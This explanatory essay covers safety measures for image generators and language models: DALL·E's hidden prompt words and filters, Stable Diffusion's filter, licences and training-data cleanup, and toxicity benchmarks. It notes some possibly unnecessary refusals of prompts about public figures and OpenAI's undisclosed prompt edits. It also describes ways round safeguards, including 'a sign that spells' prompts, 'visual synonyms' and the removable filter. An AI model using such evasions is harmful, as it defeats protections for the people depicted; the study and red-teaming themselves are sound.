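On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. It applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely as before to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not give the original rate, but it must have been at most about 8%, because 12 times that rate cannot exceed 100%.

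The announcement did not explain the technique, but users soon worked it out. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that a Twitter user named Andy Baio entered the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" the same day, and DALL·E 2 returned images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered "a person holding a sign that says" and got an image of a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK".

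DALL·E 2 added words to the end of some prompts without telling users. These words normally changed the person in the picture, but when a prompt ended with an unfinished sentence, they also became the text on the sign in the picture. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the practice to New Scientist. The magazine's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image* (2022) reported that OpenAI chose the added race and gender "with weights based on the world's population".

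Unlike reweighting, this method did not change the model, so OpenAI could introduce it without retraining and adjust it at any time. But it worked only on prompts that mentioned a person. Nichol and colleagues had found that GLIDE tended to generate churches when a user asked for a religious place, and this method would not have changed such a tendency.

Offert and Phan object that OpenAI corrected the user instead of the model. They argue that the whiteness of DALL·E 2's pictures accurately reflected the images that dominate Western visual culture and was not a statistical error. In their view, the hidden words concealed this fact just as OpenAI was turning the system into a commercial product. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist that the change was "a sticking plaster" that left the social causes untouched, and Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute criticised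 the secrecy. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, a research institute, also describes technical fixes as insufficient.

Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder told The Daily Beast that the change was "better than nothing", and that one could argue that the output is what matters, since users never see the rest. This answers part of Offert and Phan's criticism, because someone who asks for a firefighter does see a wider range of people, whatever the model has learned. It does not answer Aitken's complaint, which OpenAI could have met by telling users that it changed their prompts.

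### Google withholds Imagen and Parti

Google described Imagen in May 2022 and Parti in June, but released neither. Both models were trained partly on LAION-400M, a public image collection. Imagen's developers were concerned about misuse and stereotypes, and published neither code nor a public demonstration. Parti's developers wrote that they would not release the model, code or data without further safeguards.

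OpenAI filtered its whole dataset for sex and violence before training and then admitted users gradually, while Google filtered only part of its data and relied mainly on not releasing its models. This protected the public from anything the models might produce, but outsiders could not test them, and Google could not learn from users as OpenAI did.

OpenAI's caution could not keep image generators from the public for long. From August 2022, anyone could download the weights of Stable Diffusion, which had its own filters. As Vox noted, OpenAI had warned in its DALL·E 2 documentation that even a limited preview could encourage others to invest in similar technology. But several groups were already working on image generators, so it is hard to tell how much difference the preview made.

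### A looser filter in DALL·E 3

In October 2023, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reported that the developers had loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent training images and added narrower ones for the worst material, such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. This gave them more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. The old filters had removed a disproportionate share of pictures of women. OpenAI had compensated by reweighting the data, but the looser filters kept more of these pictures.

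A model trained this way needs more supervision afterwards. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nudity and sexual content, and it sometimes responded to innocent prompts with suggestive pictures, especially of women. One such prompt described a woman with a shocked expression, an open mouth and folded arms. Users could also easily evade prompt filters with what the card calls visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for blood.

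OpenAI built an output filter for sexual imagery. The developers trained the first version on pictures they had labelled according to the prompts used to generate them, assuming that an unsafe prompt leads to an unsafe picture. This was often wrong, so they corrected many of the labels with the help of a Microsoft image classifier.

The filter also missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive. To train it to detect these, the developers pasted a sexual image over a fifth of each of 100,000 harmless pictures. They made a second set by pasting harmless images in the same places, so that the filter could not simply learn to flag any pasted image. They also had the filter examine three sections of each picture instead of only the centre.

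| Version of the output filter | Sexual images caught, early users' pictures | Sexual images caught, 64 difficult pictures | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| Better settings and cleaner labels | 92.5% | 48.4% | 10.6% |
| With pasted images | 92.5% | 64.1% | 10.4% |
| With three sections examined | 93.9% | 78.1% | 10.4% |

The filter caught 50 of the 64 difficult pictures, up from one. It still flagged about a tenth of the harmless test images, which would be a high rate if those images resembled ordinary requests.

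When the filter flags a picture, DALL·E 3 can resubmit the prompt instead of refusing it, using the same classifier to steer the diffusion process away from sexual content, much as PPLM used a classifier to steer text. After this change, 0.7% of prompts designed to produce unintended sexual or suggestive pictures still did so.

DALL·E 3 worked through ChatGPT, which could refuse a request or rewrite it before passing it on. To limit pictures of public figures, OpenAI combined refusals, a list of names, rewritten prompts and another output filter. It tested these measures on 500 prompts from early users that had seemed likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the prompts, the image system refused another 29.0%, and 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure. Some of the refusals may have been unnecessary, because the prompts often did not name anyone.

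Prompt rewriting also replaced the hidden words added to prompts in 2022. By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young, so ChatGPT added more varied descriptions, sometimes where they made no sense. A request for tiny potato kings in a potato palace produced a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman among the potato citizens. Adding "Japanese" to the description of an old man in a park changed the scenery as well as the man. OpenAI described these errors publicly, though it had not disclosed the earlier method in July 2022.

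OpenAI still checks images at several stages. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a system that checks the prompt and any uploaded images before using them, then checks the generated image before showing it to the user.

### A quality filter with a similar bias

Filters that don't target sex or violence can still exclude some groups more than others. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited the filter used to build the LAION collections. It keeps only pictures that CLIP rates as a good match for their captions. The curators of DataComp, a research project that compares ways of filtering data, also used it. The audit applied the filter to a DataComp sample of 12.8 million captioned pictures and kept the 30% with the highest scores.

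The researchers ran a random 100,000 pictures through Amazon's face-recognition software, and about 11,000 contained exactly one face. The software classified 42.1% more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more after. The share classified as female therefore fell from about 41% to 38%. The ratio of women to men fell more than it did under DALL·E 2's filter for sex and violence, though this study counted faces and the DALL·E 2 study counted words in captions.

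Pass rates also varied with age and gender. Girls were more common in the data than boys and more likely to pass the filter, while among older people the same was true of men. Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification, because the filter tends to remove more from groups that are already scarce. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people were also less likely to pass than those that mentioned other groups, as they had been with the word list for C4. English captions passed 48% of the time, far above the average, which is unsurprising because CLIP had learned from English text.

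The CLIP filter did little to remove pornography. DataComp's curators had already run a separate filter for explicit material, but about 1% of the pictures that the researchers could categorise still came from websites classified as pornographic, violent or extremist. About a quarter of these passed the CLIP filter, compared with 30% of all pictures. At that rate, about 33 million pictures from such websites would pass the filter in DataComp's full collection of 12.8 billion.

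The audit relied on software to guess people's gender and age, and such software makes more mistakes with some groups than others. It also did not establish why the filter treated groups differently, which may be because some websites write better captions than others. The researchers did not train an image generator on the data, so they could not measure how much of the imbalance would appear in its pictures. OpenAI measured this in an experiment with two GLIDE models, in which a small shift in the captions accompanied a large shift in the pictures of chief executives.

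Curators could also try OpenAI's reweighting on a CLIP filter, since the method compares the data before and after filtering, whatever the filter's purpose. It might work less well because the CLIP filter removes 70% of the data, whereas DALL·E 2's filters removed 5%, so the remaining pictures of a scarce group would have to represent many more missing ones.

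## Filters and licences for Stable Diffusion, whose weights were public, from 2022

OpenAI could add words to prompts, check pictures and close accounts because DALL·E 2 ran only on its own servers. On 22 August 2022, Stability AI and its partners gave up most of that control by publishing the weights of a similar image generator, Stable Diffusion. They added an output filter for sexual images and a licence that forbade certain uses, but neither could stop a determined user. In November, Stability AI filtered the training data instead, so strictly that version 2.0 had trouble drawing people. It relaxed the data filter in December. A year later, researchers at Stanford found links to child abuse images in the dataset behind the model.

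### The case for release and the case against

Stable Diffusion grew out of research at LMU Munich and the company Runway, and Stability AI provided the computers. Training cost about $600,000, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but the finished weights took up only 4.2 gigabytes and ran on cheap home hardware. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported that more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million pictures a day before the release. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had early access. Their early access lasted about two weeks, whereas OpenAI had spread the release of GPT-2 over nine months.

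The training data came from LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion web pictures and their captions compiled by the German non-profit LAION. Stable Diffusion's developers used the English part, about 2.3 billion pictures, and then fine-tuned the model on the more attractive ones. LAION had labelled pictures that were probably explicit or disturbing but left them in so that users of the dataset could decide for themselves. *Safe Latent Diffusion*, by Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, reports that the developers kept them too.

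Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, objected to a few companies deciding who could use such models. He told a columnist for the Taipei Times (2022) that control should not belong to "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto". Stability AI (2023) later told the US Congress that it released models openly "to promote access for all" and that developers could build on them freely. It also argued that openness lets researchers and authorities examine how a model works. This argument has some support, since outsiders carried out most of the tests described below and could not have run them on Google's unreleased Imagen.

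The columnist called the aim noble but risky. Photoshop might produce a better fake of a politician, but Stable Diffusion was free, needed much less skill and let users try again until they got a convincing picture.

In September 2022 Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California, asked the White House to act against "unsafe releases" of this kind, using export controls if necessary. In her letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, she cited generated pictures of beaten Asian women and pornography of real people. She also quoted Mostaque telling users who wanted to make sexual or offensive pictures to do so on their own hardware after the release. Eshoo supported wider access to AI but argued that Stability AI should have foreseen the misuse. She compared such models to nuclear materials, which can also serve good and terrible purposes.

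*The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defended open release. Neither side could measure the harm because, as Eshoo noted, nobody can know how many illegal pictures people make on private computers, whereas OpenAI could count the violations it caught.

### A licence with forbidden uses

The weights came with CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), a licence named partly after the "responsible AI licence". It irrevocably allows anyone to copy, change or sell the model without paying a fee. In return, users agree not to use it for 11 listed purposes, including breaking the law, exploiting minors, spreading false information to harm others, harassment, discrimination and giving medical advice.

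The licence's list of prohibited uses does not mention pornography or violent images, both of which OpenAI banned from DALL·E 2. A lawful erotic picture of an imaginary adult therefore complied with the licence. Some of the listed uses, such as predicting who will commit a crime, have little to do with generating images, because the drafters adapted the licence from the one for BLOOM, a language model.

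Anyone who passes on the model, alters it or offers it as an online service must include the same restrictions in their own terms. The licensors claim no rights over the pictures and hold users accountable for them. They also reserve the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if someone violates the licence. Stability AI could restrict use on its own website, DreamStudio, but it had no connection to a copy on someone's home computer.

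The licence is vague about enforcement. Redistributors must include the restrictions as "an enforceable provision", but Mitchell (2023), a lawyer, asks who may enforce them in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*. Suppose one company improves another's model and a stranger uses the improved version to harass someone. Mitchell could not tell whether the victim or the first company could sue the stranger, or whether the second company was obliged to. A stronger licence could have given victims the right to sue and required developers to report suspected violations.

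The closely related BigScience licence left enforcement to each licensor's discretion. RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* argues that the restrictions deter misuse even when nobody enforces them, because enforcement is always possible, but concedes that this may not be enough for openly released models. Mitchell agrees that a credible threat of legal action can work, but only against people who can be identified and have something to lose. A company selling an app fits that description better than an anonymous user does.

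The legal basis for such a threat is also uncertain. A software company can usually sue for copyright infringement when someone breaks its licence. But Lemley and Henderson (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably does not protect model weights, partly because they are functional and may have no human author. A licensor might still sue for breach of contract, but would have to find the user and show that the two had a contract.

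A hosted service avoids most of these problems. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), an early proposal for such licences, notes that ending a customer's access is easier than pursuing a long and expensive lawsuit.

Licences that restrict how a model may be used spread quickly. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) found that these licences' share of licensed models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24%, or 41,700 models, in January 2024. Image generators were the most common type of model under these licences, which the researchers attribute to Stable Diffusion. Some of the growth did not reflect developers' choices, because every altered version of a model had to carry the same restrictions.

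By 2025 the share had fallen to about 12%, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025). The paper also found that developers had hardly any tools for detecting violations and that no court had tested the restrictions.

### How the output filter worked

Stability AI called its output filter a safety classifier and turned it on by default. The company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the filter's purpose as removing pictures that "may not be desired by the model user", which suggests it was meant more to spare users unpleasant surprises than to prevent misuse.

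The filter relied on CLIP, which gives a picture and a phrase similar lists of numbers, or vectors, if they fit each other. The filter contained stored vectors for 17 unwanted concepts, and Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, explains how it used them:

1. Stable Diffusion generates a picture, and CLIP turns it into a vector.
2. The software measures how similar this vector is to each of the 17 stored ones.
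3. If any similarity exceeds the threshold for that concept, the user gets a black image instead of the picture.

The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ × ‖**b**‖)

For each concept, the software then calculates

score = similarity − threshold + adjustment

and blocks the picture if the score is above zero. The adjustment is normally zero. A separate list of "special care" concepts can raise it to 0.01, which makes all 17 checks slightly stricter. Suppose that a concept has a threshold of 0.200 and a picture has a similarity of 0.195. The score is −0.005, so the picture passes. If the picture also matches a special-care concept, the score becomes 0.005 and the user sees a black image.

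This design needed no labelled pictures, unlike the classifiers that OpenAI trained for DALL·E 2. But the developers published the 17 concepts only as numbers, so users could not tell why the filter had blocked something. Boykis asked for a picture of dolphins, got a black image, and could only guess that the blocked picture had been too close to one of the sexual concepts.

### What the filter blocked and missed

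The filter covered sexual content but not violence, and users could evade or remove it.

*Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (Stöckl, 2022) provides a rough measure of how often the filter interfered with ordinary use. Stöckl took 26,204 nouns for objects from WordNet, a dictionary database, and used each noun's definition as a prompt for ten pictures. The filter blacked out 4,620 of the 262,040 results, or 1.76%. One false positive was a picture for "system clock", a computer component. The filter also let some explicit pictures through, and Stöckl concluded that it was unreliable.

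The 1.76% blocking rate includes pictures that the filter was right to block, and Stöckl did not count the mistakes. Since nearly all the definitions described harmless things, the false-positive rate was probably no higher than about 1.8%. That is low for a single picture, but someone who made 50 could expect about one black image.

Misses were more common. *DiffusionDB* (2022) reported that its collection of pictures, made by users on Stability AI's Discord server, included explicit ones that neither the filter nor the moderators had caught. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a project that invited people to try to get unsafe pictures from image generators, the filter flagged only 40% of the pictures that people had marked as unsafe. Many of the pictures it missed were violent or stereotyped, which the filter was not designed to detect.

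*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) reports a more favourable figure, with the filter correctly classifying 80% of 1,992 generated pictures. Two researchers had labelled a sample and kept only the pictures on which they agreed. Since just 295 of these were unsafe, a filter that passed every picture would have been right 85% of the time.

### Steering away from a described concept

The output filter could only discard a finished picture. Schramowski and colleagues, several of them at the Technical University of Darmstadt, instead tried to change the picture while the model was producing it. Their method, Safe Latent Diffusion, uses what the model has already learned about unwanted content, as self-debiasing did for text, and needs no extra training or separate classifier.

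Ordinary guidance compares two noise predictions at each step, one with the user's caption and one without. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third, made with a written description of what to avoid. The researchers' description was a list of about 20 terms, including "violence", "nudity", "suicide" and "weapons". If *N* is the prediction without a caption, *C* the prediction with the user's caption and *U* the one with the unwanted description, the software uses

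prediction used = *N* + *s* × (*C* − *N* − μ × (*U* − *N*))

With μ at zero, this is the ordinary guidance formula. A higher μ pushes the picture away from the unwanted concept. Each prediction consists of thousands of numbers, and the software sets μ for each of them separately:

μ = the smaller of 1 and *k* × |*C* − *U*|, if *C* − *U* < λ; otherwise μ = 0

Here *k* sets the strength of the correction, and λ determines how many numbers it affects. (The paper prints "max" where this formula takes the smaller value, but its text describes a cap at 1.) Suppose *k* is 1,000 and λ is 0.01. If *N* is 0, *C* is 0.010 and *U* is 0.015 for one of the numbers, then *C* − *U* is −0.005 and μ is 1. The caption alone would raise this number by 0.010 × *s*, but with the correction it falls by 0.005 × *s*. If *C* is 0.030 and *U* is 0.010 for another number, the difference is above λ, so the software does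 not correct it.

In all but the strongest setting, the correction begins after 7 to 15 of the roughly 50 steps. By then the model has laid out the picture, so the correction mostly changes details. A momentum term strengthens the correction wherever its direction has stayed the same for several steps.

The researchers proposed four settings because people want different things from an image generator. The weakest removes splashes of blood but may leave nudity that an adult artist might want in an oil painting. The medium setting tends to add a bikini, and the two strongest add progressively more clothing.

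### The 4,703 test prompts

Schramowski and colleagues tested the method on real users' prompts. They searched Lexica, a website that collects Stable Diffusion pictures and their prompts, for 26 words and phrases related to seven kinds of unwanted content. After removing duplicates, they had 4,703 prompts, which they called I2P, for "inappropriate image prompts".

Perspective API rated only 1.5% of these prompts as toxic, and toxicity scores barely predicted which prompts produced unwanted images. A filter that searched prompts for offensive words would therefore have missed nearly all of them.

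The researchers generated ten pictures for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked them with two classifiers, NudeNet for exposed genitals and Q16 for a wide range of disturbing content. The table shows the share of pictures that at least one classifier flagged.

| Kind of content | Unchanged model | Negative prompt | Weak setting | Medium | Strong | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
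| Hate | 40% | 18% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Harassment | 34% | 16% | 24% | 17% | 13% | 9% |
| Violence | 43% | 24% | 36% | 23% | 17% | 14% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 16% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| Sexual | 35% | 12% | 23% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Shocking | 52% | 28% | 41% | 30% | 20% | 13% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 14% | 23% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Overall | 39% | 18% | 29% | 19% | 13% | 9% |

A negative prompt is a simpler technique that many users already knew. The software replaces *N* with *U* in the ordinary guidance formula. This worked about as well as the medium setting, but it changed the whole picture more and kept users from using negative prompts for their own purposes, such as avoiding misshapen hands.

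Q16 often flags harmless pictures. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that its false-positive rate is close to the rates in the last column, so most of the remaining 9% may be mistakes. The same error inflates the rates in the first column. If the classifiers wrongly flagged 9% of harmless pictures and missed no harmful ones, the unchanged model's true rate would be about 33%.

The method was less effective on some prompts. On average, 96% of the pictures from the worst prompt in a random set of 25 would be unwanted with the unchanged model, and 60% would still be unwanted with the method's strongest setting.

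The method also reduced a bias that came from the training data. Without it, more than 75% of the pictures generated for "japanese body" showed nudity, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. Of the 100 pictures in the training data closest to that phrase, 90 were explicit. The strong setting lowered the rates to 12% for Japan and about 9% on average. Countries with higher rates before still tended to have higher rates afterwards.

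Steering did little visible harm to the pictures. Survey participants judged the steered picture at least as good as the original in about 63% of cases, and at least as faithful to the prompt in about 60%. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that people slightly preferred the steered pictures, but these figures include ties, so they don't establish a preference. Scores on an automatic measure of image quality got somewhat worse with stronger steering settings.

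Safe Latent Diffusion depends on the model's knowledge of what to avoid, so its developers advised against removing all such material from the training data. They also recognised that others could use the technique for censorship, and urged anyone who adopted it to disclose what it suppressed. Researchers have kept using the I2P prompts, and *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) used them to test a newer safeguard.

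### Version 2.0 and the missing people

For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI filtered the training data with LAION's nudity detector, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. The detector scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. Stability AI set the threshold at 0.1, so the filter could exclude even pictures rated as probably harmless.

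Mostaque explained the decision in a message to users, quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Because the weights were public, he said, the company had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW". (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual content.) A model that has learned to draw both children and sexual scenes can combine them, and once people have downloaded it, no developer can check their prompts or pictures. Removing children would have made the model useless for family scenes, school books and much else, so the company removed the sexual images.

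Many users called this censorship. A group named Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for unrestricted models, and one of its moderators argued that nobody restricts what an artist's brush can draw. Mostaque replied that no critic had given a good reason to publish a model trained on both kinds of pictures. He said adding material to a model is much easier than removing it, so leaving sexual content out of the base model let users decide whether to add it back by fine-tuning.

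This reply also shows the filter's limits. If ordinary users could restore what it had removed, so could people who wanted to misuse the model, and version 1 remained available. The filter made abuse less convenient and kept the company from supplying the removed capability itself.

Users also complained that version 2.0 was worse at imitating living artists and drawing celebrities, which the filter did not cause. Many assumed that Stability AI had removed these artists and celebrities. Mostaque attributed the change to a new text encoder, the part of the system that interprets prompts. The company had replaced OpenAI's CLIP with an encoder trained on LAION's data, which contained fewer artists and celebrities. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, reported that Mostaque was less willing to discuss whether the company also wanted to avoid lawsuits.

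According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", an effect the company had not intended. Version 2.0 drew buildings, landscapes and animals better than before, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. A nudity detector reacts to skin and bodies, so most of its false positives are likely to be ordinary pictures of people. DALL·E 2's filter had similarly removed more women than men.

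On 7 December, about two weeks after version 2.0, the company released version 2.1 with a much looser filter. According to the model card on Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* page, engineers trained version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps with the threshold at 0.1, then for 155,000 steps with it at 0.98. At 0.98, the filter removed only pictures that the detector rated almost certainly unsafe.

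Stability AI said the looser filter still removed adult content and mainly reduced false positives. It published no counts, so outsiders could not tell how many explicit pictures had returned. If the scores worked as probabilities, a picture with a 90% chance of being explicit would have stayed in. The company had moved the threshold almost from one end of the scale to the other, and an intermediate setting might have restored most of the pictures of people while letting in fewer explicit ones.

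Filtering the training data reduced unwanted nudity. Schramowski and colleagues repeated their test of 50 countries on version 2.0 and found less nudity than in version 1.4, though more than in version 1.4 with Safe Latent Diffusion. Version 2.0 with Safe Latent Diffusion produced the least. The text encoder was trained on unfiltered data, which may explain some of the remaining nudity.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

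Mostaque assumed that a model would have to combine two lawful kinds of picture to depict child abuse. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B also linked to actual abuse images. David Thiel, who led the work, used LAION's nudity scores to pick out suspicious entries and compared the pictures with databases of known abuse material, without having to look at them. He found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000.

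That is fewer than one link in a million, but the true number was probably higher, since many links no longer worked and the databases contain only images that someone has already reported. Each image also records the abuse of a real child, so even a rate this low matters. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless safeguards had been added to them.

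LAION had published links and captions, not the pictures, and had warned against using the dataset in products without careful checks. But anyone who trained a model on it had to download the pictures, and could unknowingly possess illegal ones. LAION took the dataset offline that month.

In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Child protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, supplied lists of known links and digital fingerprints of images. LAION removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. It also offered an edition without most of the other sexual content. The reissue helps developers training new models but does not change models already trained on the old data.

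### Rules and law in 2026

Stability AI still publishes weights. It releases its most capable models under a licence that forbids unlawful or exploitative use, according to its *Stable Safety* page, which also lists partnerships with child protection groups. The new terms cannot replace those of 2022, because the original licence was irrevocable. By late 2023, developers had downloaded the company's models more than 100 million times, according to Stability AI's *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*.

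Versions of Stable Diffusion altered by other people are a larger problem than the original files. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes on Demand* summarises a 2025 study of publicly downloadable models, including versions of Stable Diffusion, on the sharing websites Hugging Face and Civitai. Of the models made to imitate a particular real person, 96% targeted women. Many were evidently meant for making sexual pictures, although the websites' terms forbade this.

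Lawmakers have since created rules that don't depend on a licence. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of people, including generated ones, without their consent. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. The European Union has amended its AI Act to ban nonconsensual sexual AI content. *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?* (Yokota, 2026) explains that the ban has conditions concerning consent and the provider of the system, while a separate law, the Digital Services Act, covers reporting and remedies.

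American courts may also decide how far a developer is responsible. New plaintiffs joined a class action against Stability AI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in July 2026, as Huo (2026) reported in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*. They say people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children. Stable Diffusion's original licence holds users accountable for the pictures they make and excludes the developers' liability for damages, but the people shown in such pictures did not agree to it.

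## How the systems differed when tested side by side

Most of the failure rates given so far come from developers who tested their own systems with their own prompts, so the rates cannot be used to tell which system was safer. A few researchers gave several systems the same prompts and scored the outputs the same way, but their rankings still disagree. In 2022, Meta found its language model OPT-175B more toxic than GPT-3, while Stanford University found it less toxic. The text comparisons also depend on Perspective API, whose toxicity scores changed over the years and which Jigsaw will close on 31 December 2026.

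### Ten systems and the measures around them

The table lists what the developers did at each of the five points of intervention. A dash means they announced no safety measure of that kind.

| System | Training data | Fine-tuning | Steering | Prompt and output filters | Access and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Blocklist of words and Reddit forums | – | – | – | Staged release, then public weights |
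| GPT-3 | Limited filtering of toxic text | – | – | Output filter that customers had to apply | Approval of applications, rules of use |
| BlenderBot | – | Safety trained into version 2 | – | Separate classifier in versions 1 and 3 | Mostly public weights; version 3's website for US adults only |
| LaMDA | – | On human safety labels | – | Model's own ratings removed unsafe replies | Not released |
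| InstructGPT | As GPT-3 | Written answers and RLHF, mainly for helpfulness | – | As GPT-3 | As GPT-3 |
| OPT-175B | – | – | – | – | Researchers on request, non-commercial licence |
| DALL·E 2 | Sexual and violent images removed, the rest reweighted | – | – | Prompt and upload filters, hidden words in prompts | Waiting list, rules of use, account closures |
| Imagen | Partly filtered for pornography and toxic text | – | – | – | Not released |
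| Stable Diffusion 1 | – | – | – | Removable filter for sexual images | Public weights, licence with forbidden uses |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Nudity filter, strict in 2.0 and loose in 2.1 | – | – | – | Public weights, similar licence |

Only the access column has an entry for every system. The steering column is empty, perhaps partly because early methods such as PPLM were so slow.

Developers fine-tuned only text systems for safety, while three of the four image generators had filtered training data. Developers who kept a model's weights private could also add filters and rules outside it, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2.

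### Meta's comparison of OPT-175B with GPT-3

Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3 in size and ability, so that outside researchers could study such a model's weights. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) explain that they applied no method for reducing toxicity or bias because their main goal was to replicate GPT-3. They considered the technology not yet ready for commercial use.

Meta tested OPT-175B on 10,000 random prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, with the usual 25 continuations for each, and averaged the toxicity scores separately for mild and more toxic prompts. OPT-175B scored higher than both GPT-3, which Meta accessed through OpenAI's API, and PaLM, a larger Google model. All three models produced more toxic text when the prompts were more toxic.

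Meta suspected that the cause was unmoderated social media text in the training data, which included a large collection of Reddit discussions. Exposure to such text would make a model better at both producing and recognising abuse. This explanation fits another of Meta's tests, in which models had to identify racist or sexist statements. Without examples, OPT-175B had an F1 score of 0.67, against 0.63 for GPT-3. With several examples and a choice of three answers, OPT-175B scored 0.81 and GPT-3 scored 0.67.

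The explanation is plausible, but Meta did not train a version without the Reddit text to check it. For the second test, Zhang and colleagues also suggested that OpenAI's API might include safety controls that the original GPT-3 lacked. If so, the toxicity test may have compared an unprotected model with a partly protected one.

OPT-175B was more toxic than GPT-3 but not more biased on every test. On a test of paired sentences, OPT-175B rated the stereotypical sentence as more likely in 69.5% of pairs, compared with 67.2% for GPT-3, although it was less biased than GPT-3 about religion. The two models scored about the same on a second stereotype test.

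Meta's dialogue tests give clearer evidence about fine-tuning because they included both BlenderBot and its base model. On adversarial messages, where a lower score is safer, the base model scored 0.439 and the fine-tuned BlenderBot 0.194. OPT-175B scored 0.283, although it was about 65 times as large as BlenderBot. On messages that were themselves unsafe, OPT-175B did worst, scoring 0.567 against BlenderBot's 0.250. Because BlenderBot had been fine-tuned on carefully chosen conversations, Meta recommended similar fine-tuning for anyone building a dialogue system on OPT-175B.

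### HELM's thirty language models

Later that year, Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) made a much broader comparison, testing 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions. Its benchmark, HELM, covers 42 kinds of task and measures seven things, including toxicity. The team chose Perspective API to measure toxicity over newer and possibly better classifiers because other researchers had already studied its flaws at length.

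Each model wrote five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. HELM's main toxicity measure is the toxic fraction, the share of continuations that Perspective API classifies as toxic. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) lists the results for most of the models below.

| Model | Toxic fraction, harmless prompts | Toxic fraction, toxic prompts |
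|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.4% | 10.5% |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI, trained to follow instructions) | 2.5% | 10.1% |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model | 2.4% | 9.3% |
| YaLM (Yandex) | 2.8% | 15.7% |
| Cohere's largest model, June 2022 | 0.1% | 1.9% |

The kind of prompt usually affected toxicity more than the choice of model did. After harmless prompts, no model produced toxic text more than 5% of the time. Liang and colleagues also used BOLD, a set of openings from Wikipedia articles about professions, religions and other groups. On these milder prompts, a smaller version of OPT produced toxic text 1.8% of the time, and every other model stayed below 1%. Toxic output was rare for every model in everyday tasks such as summarising. After toxic prompts, OpenAI's instruction-following model was hardly less toxic than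 GPT-3, which matches OpenAI's earlier finding for InstructGPT without an instruction to be respectful.

HELM rated OPT-175B less toxic than GPT-3 on both kinds of prompt, the reverse of Meta's result. Both studies took their prompts from the same collection, but Meta averaged the toxicity scores, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 made a model look worse. HELM counted only the outputs that scored above 0.5, so the same rise made no difference. A model that is often slightly rude can therefore do worse on Meta's measure and better on HELM's than one that is occasionally abusive. HELM also used Perspective API's score for the first section of text that the tool identified, while the usual procedure scores the whole passage. Nobody has established which of these differences reversed the order.

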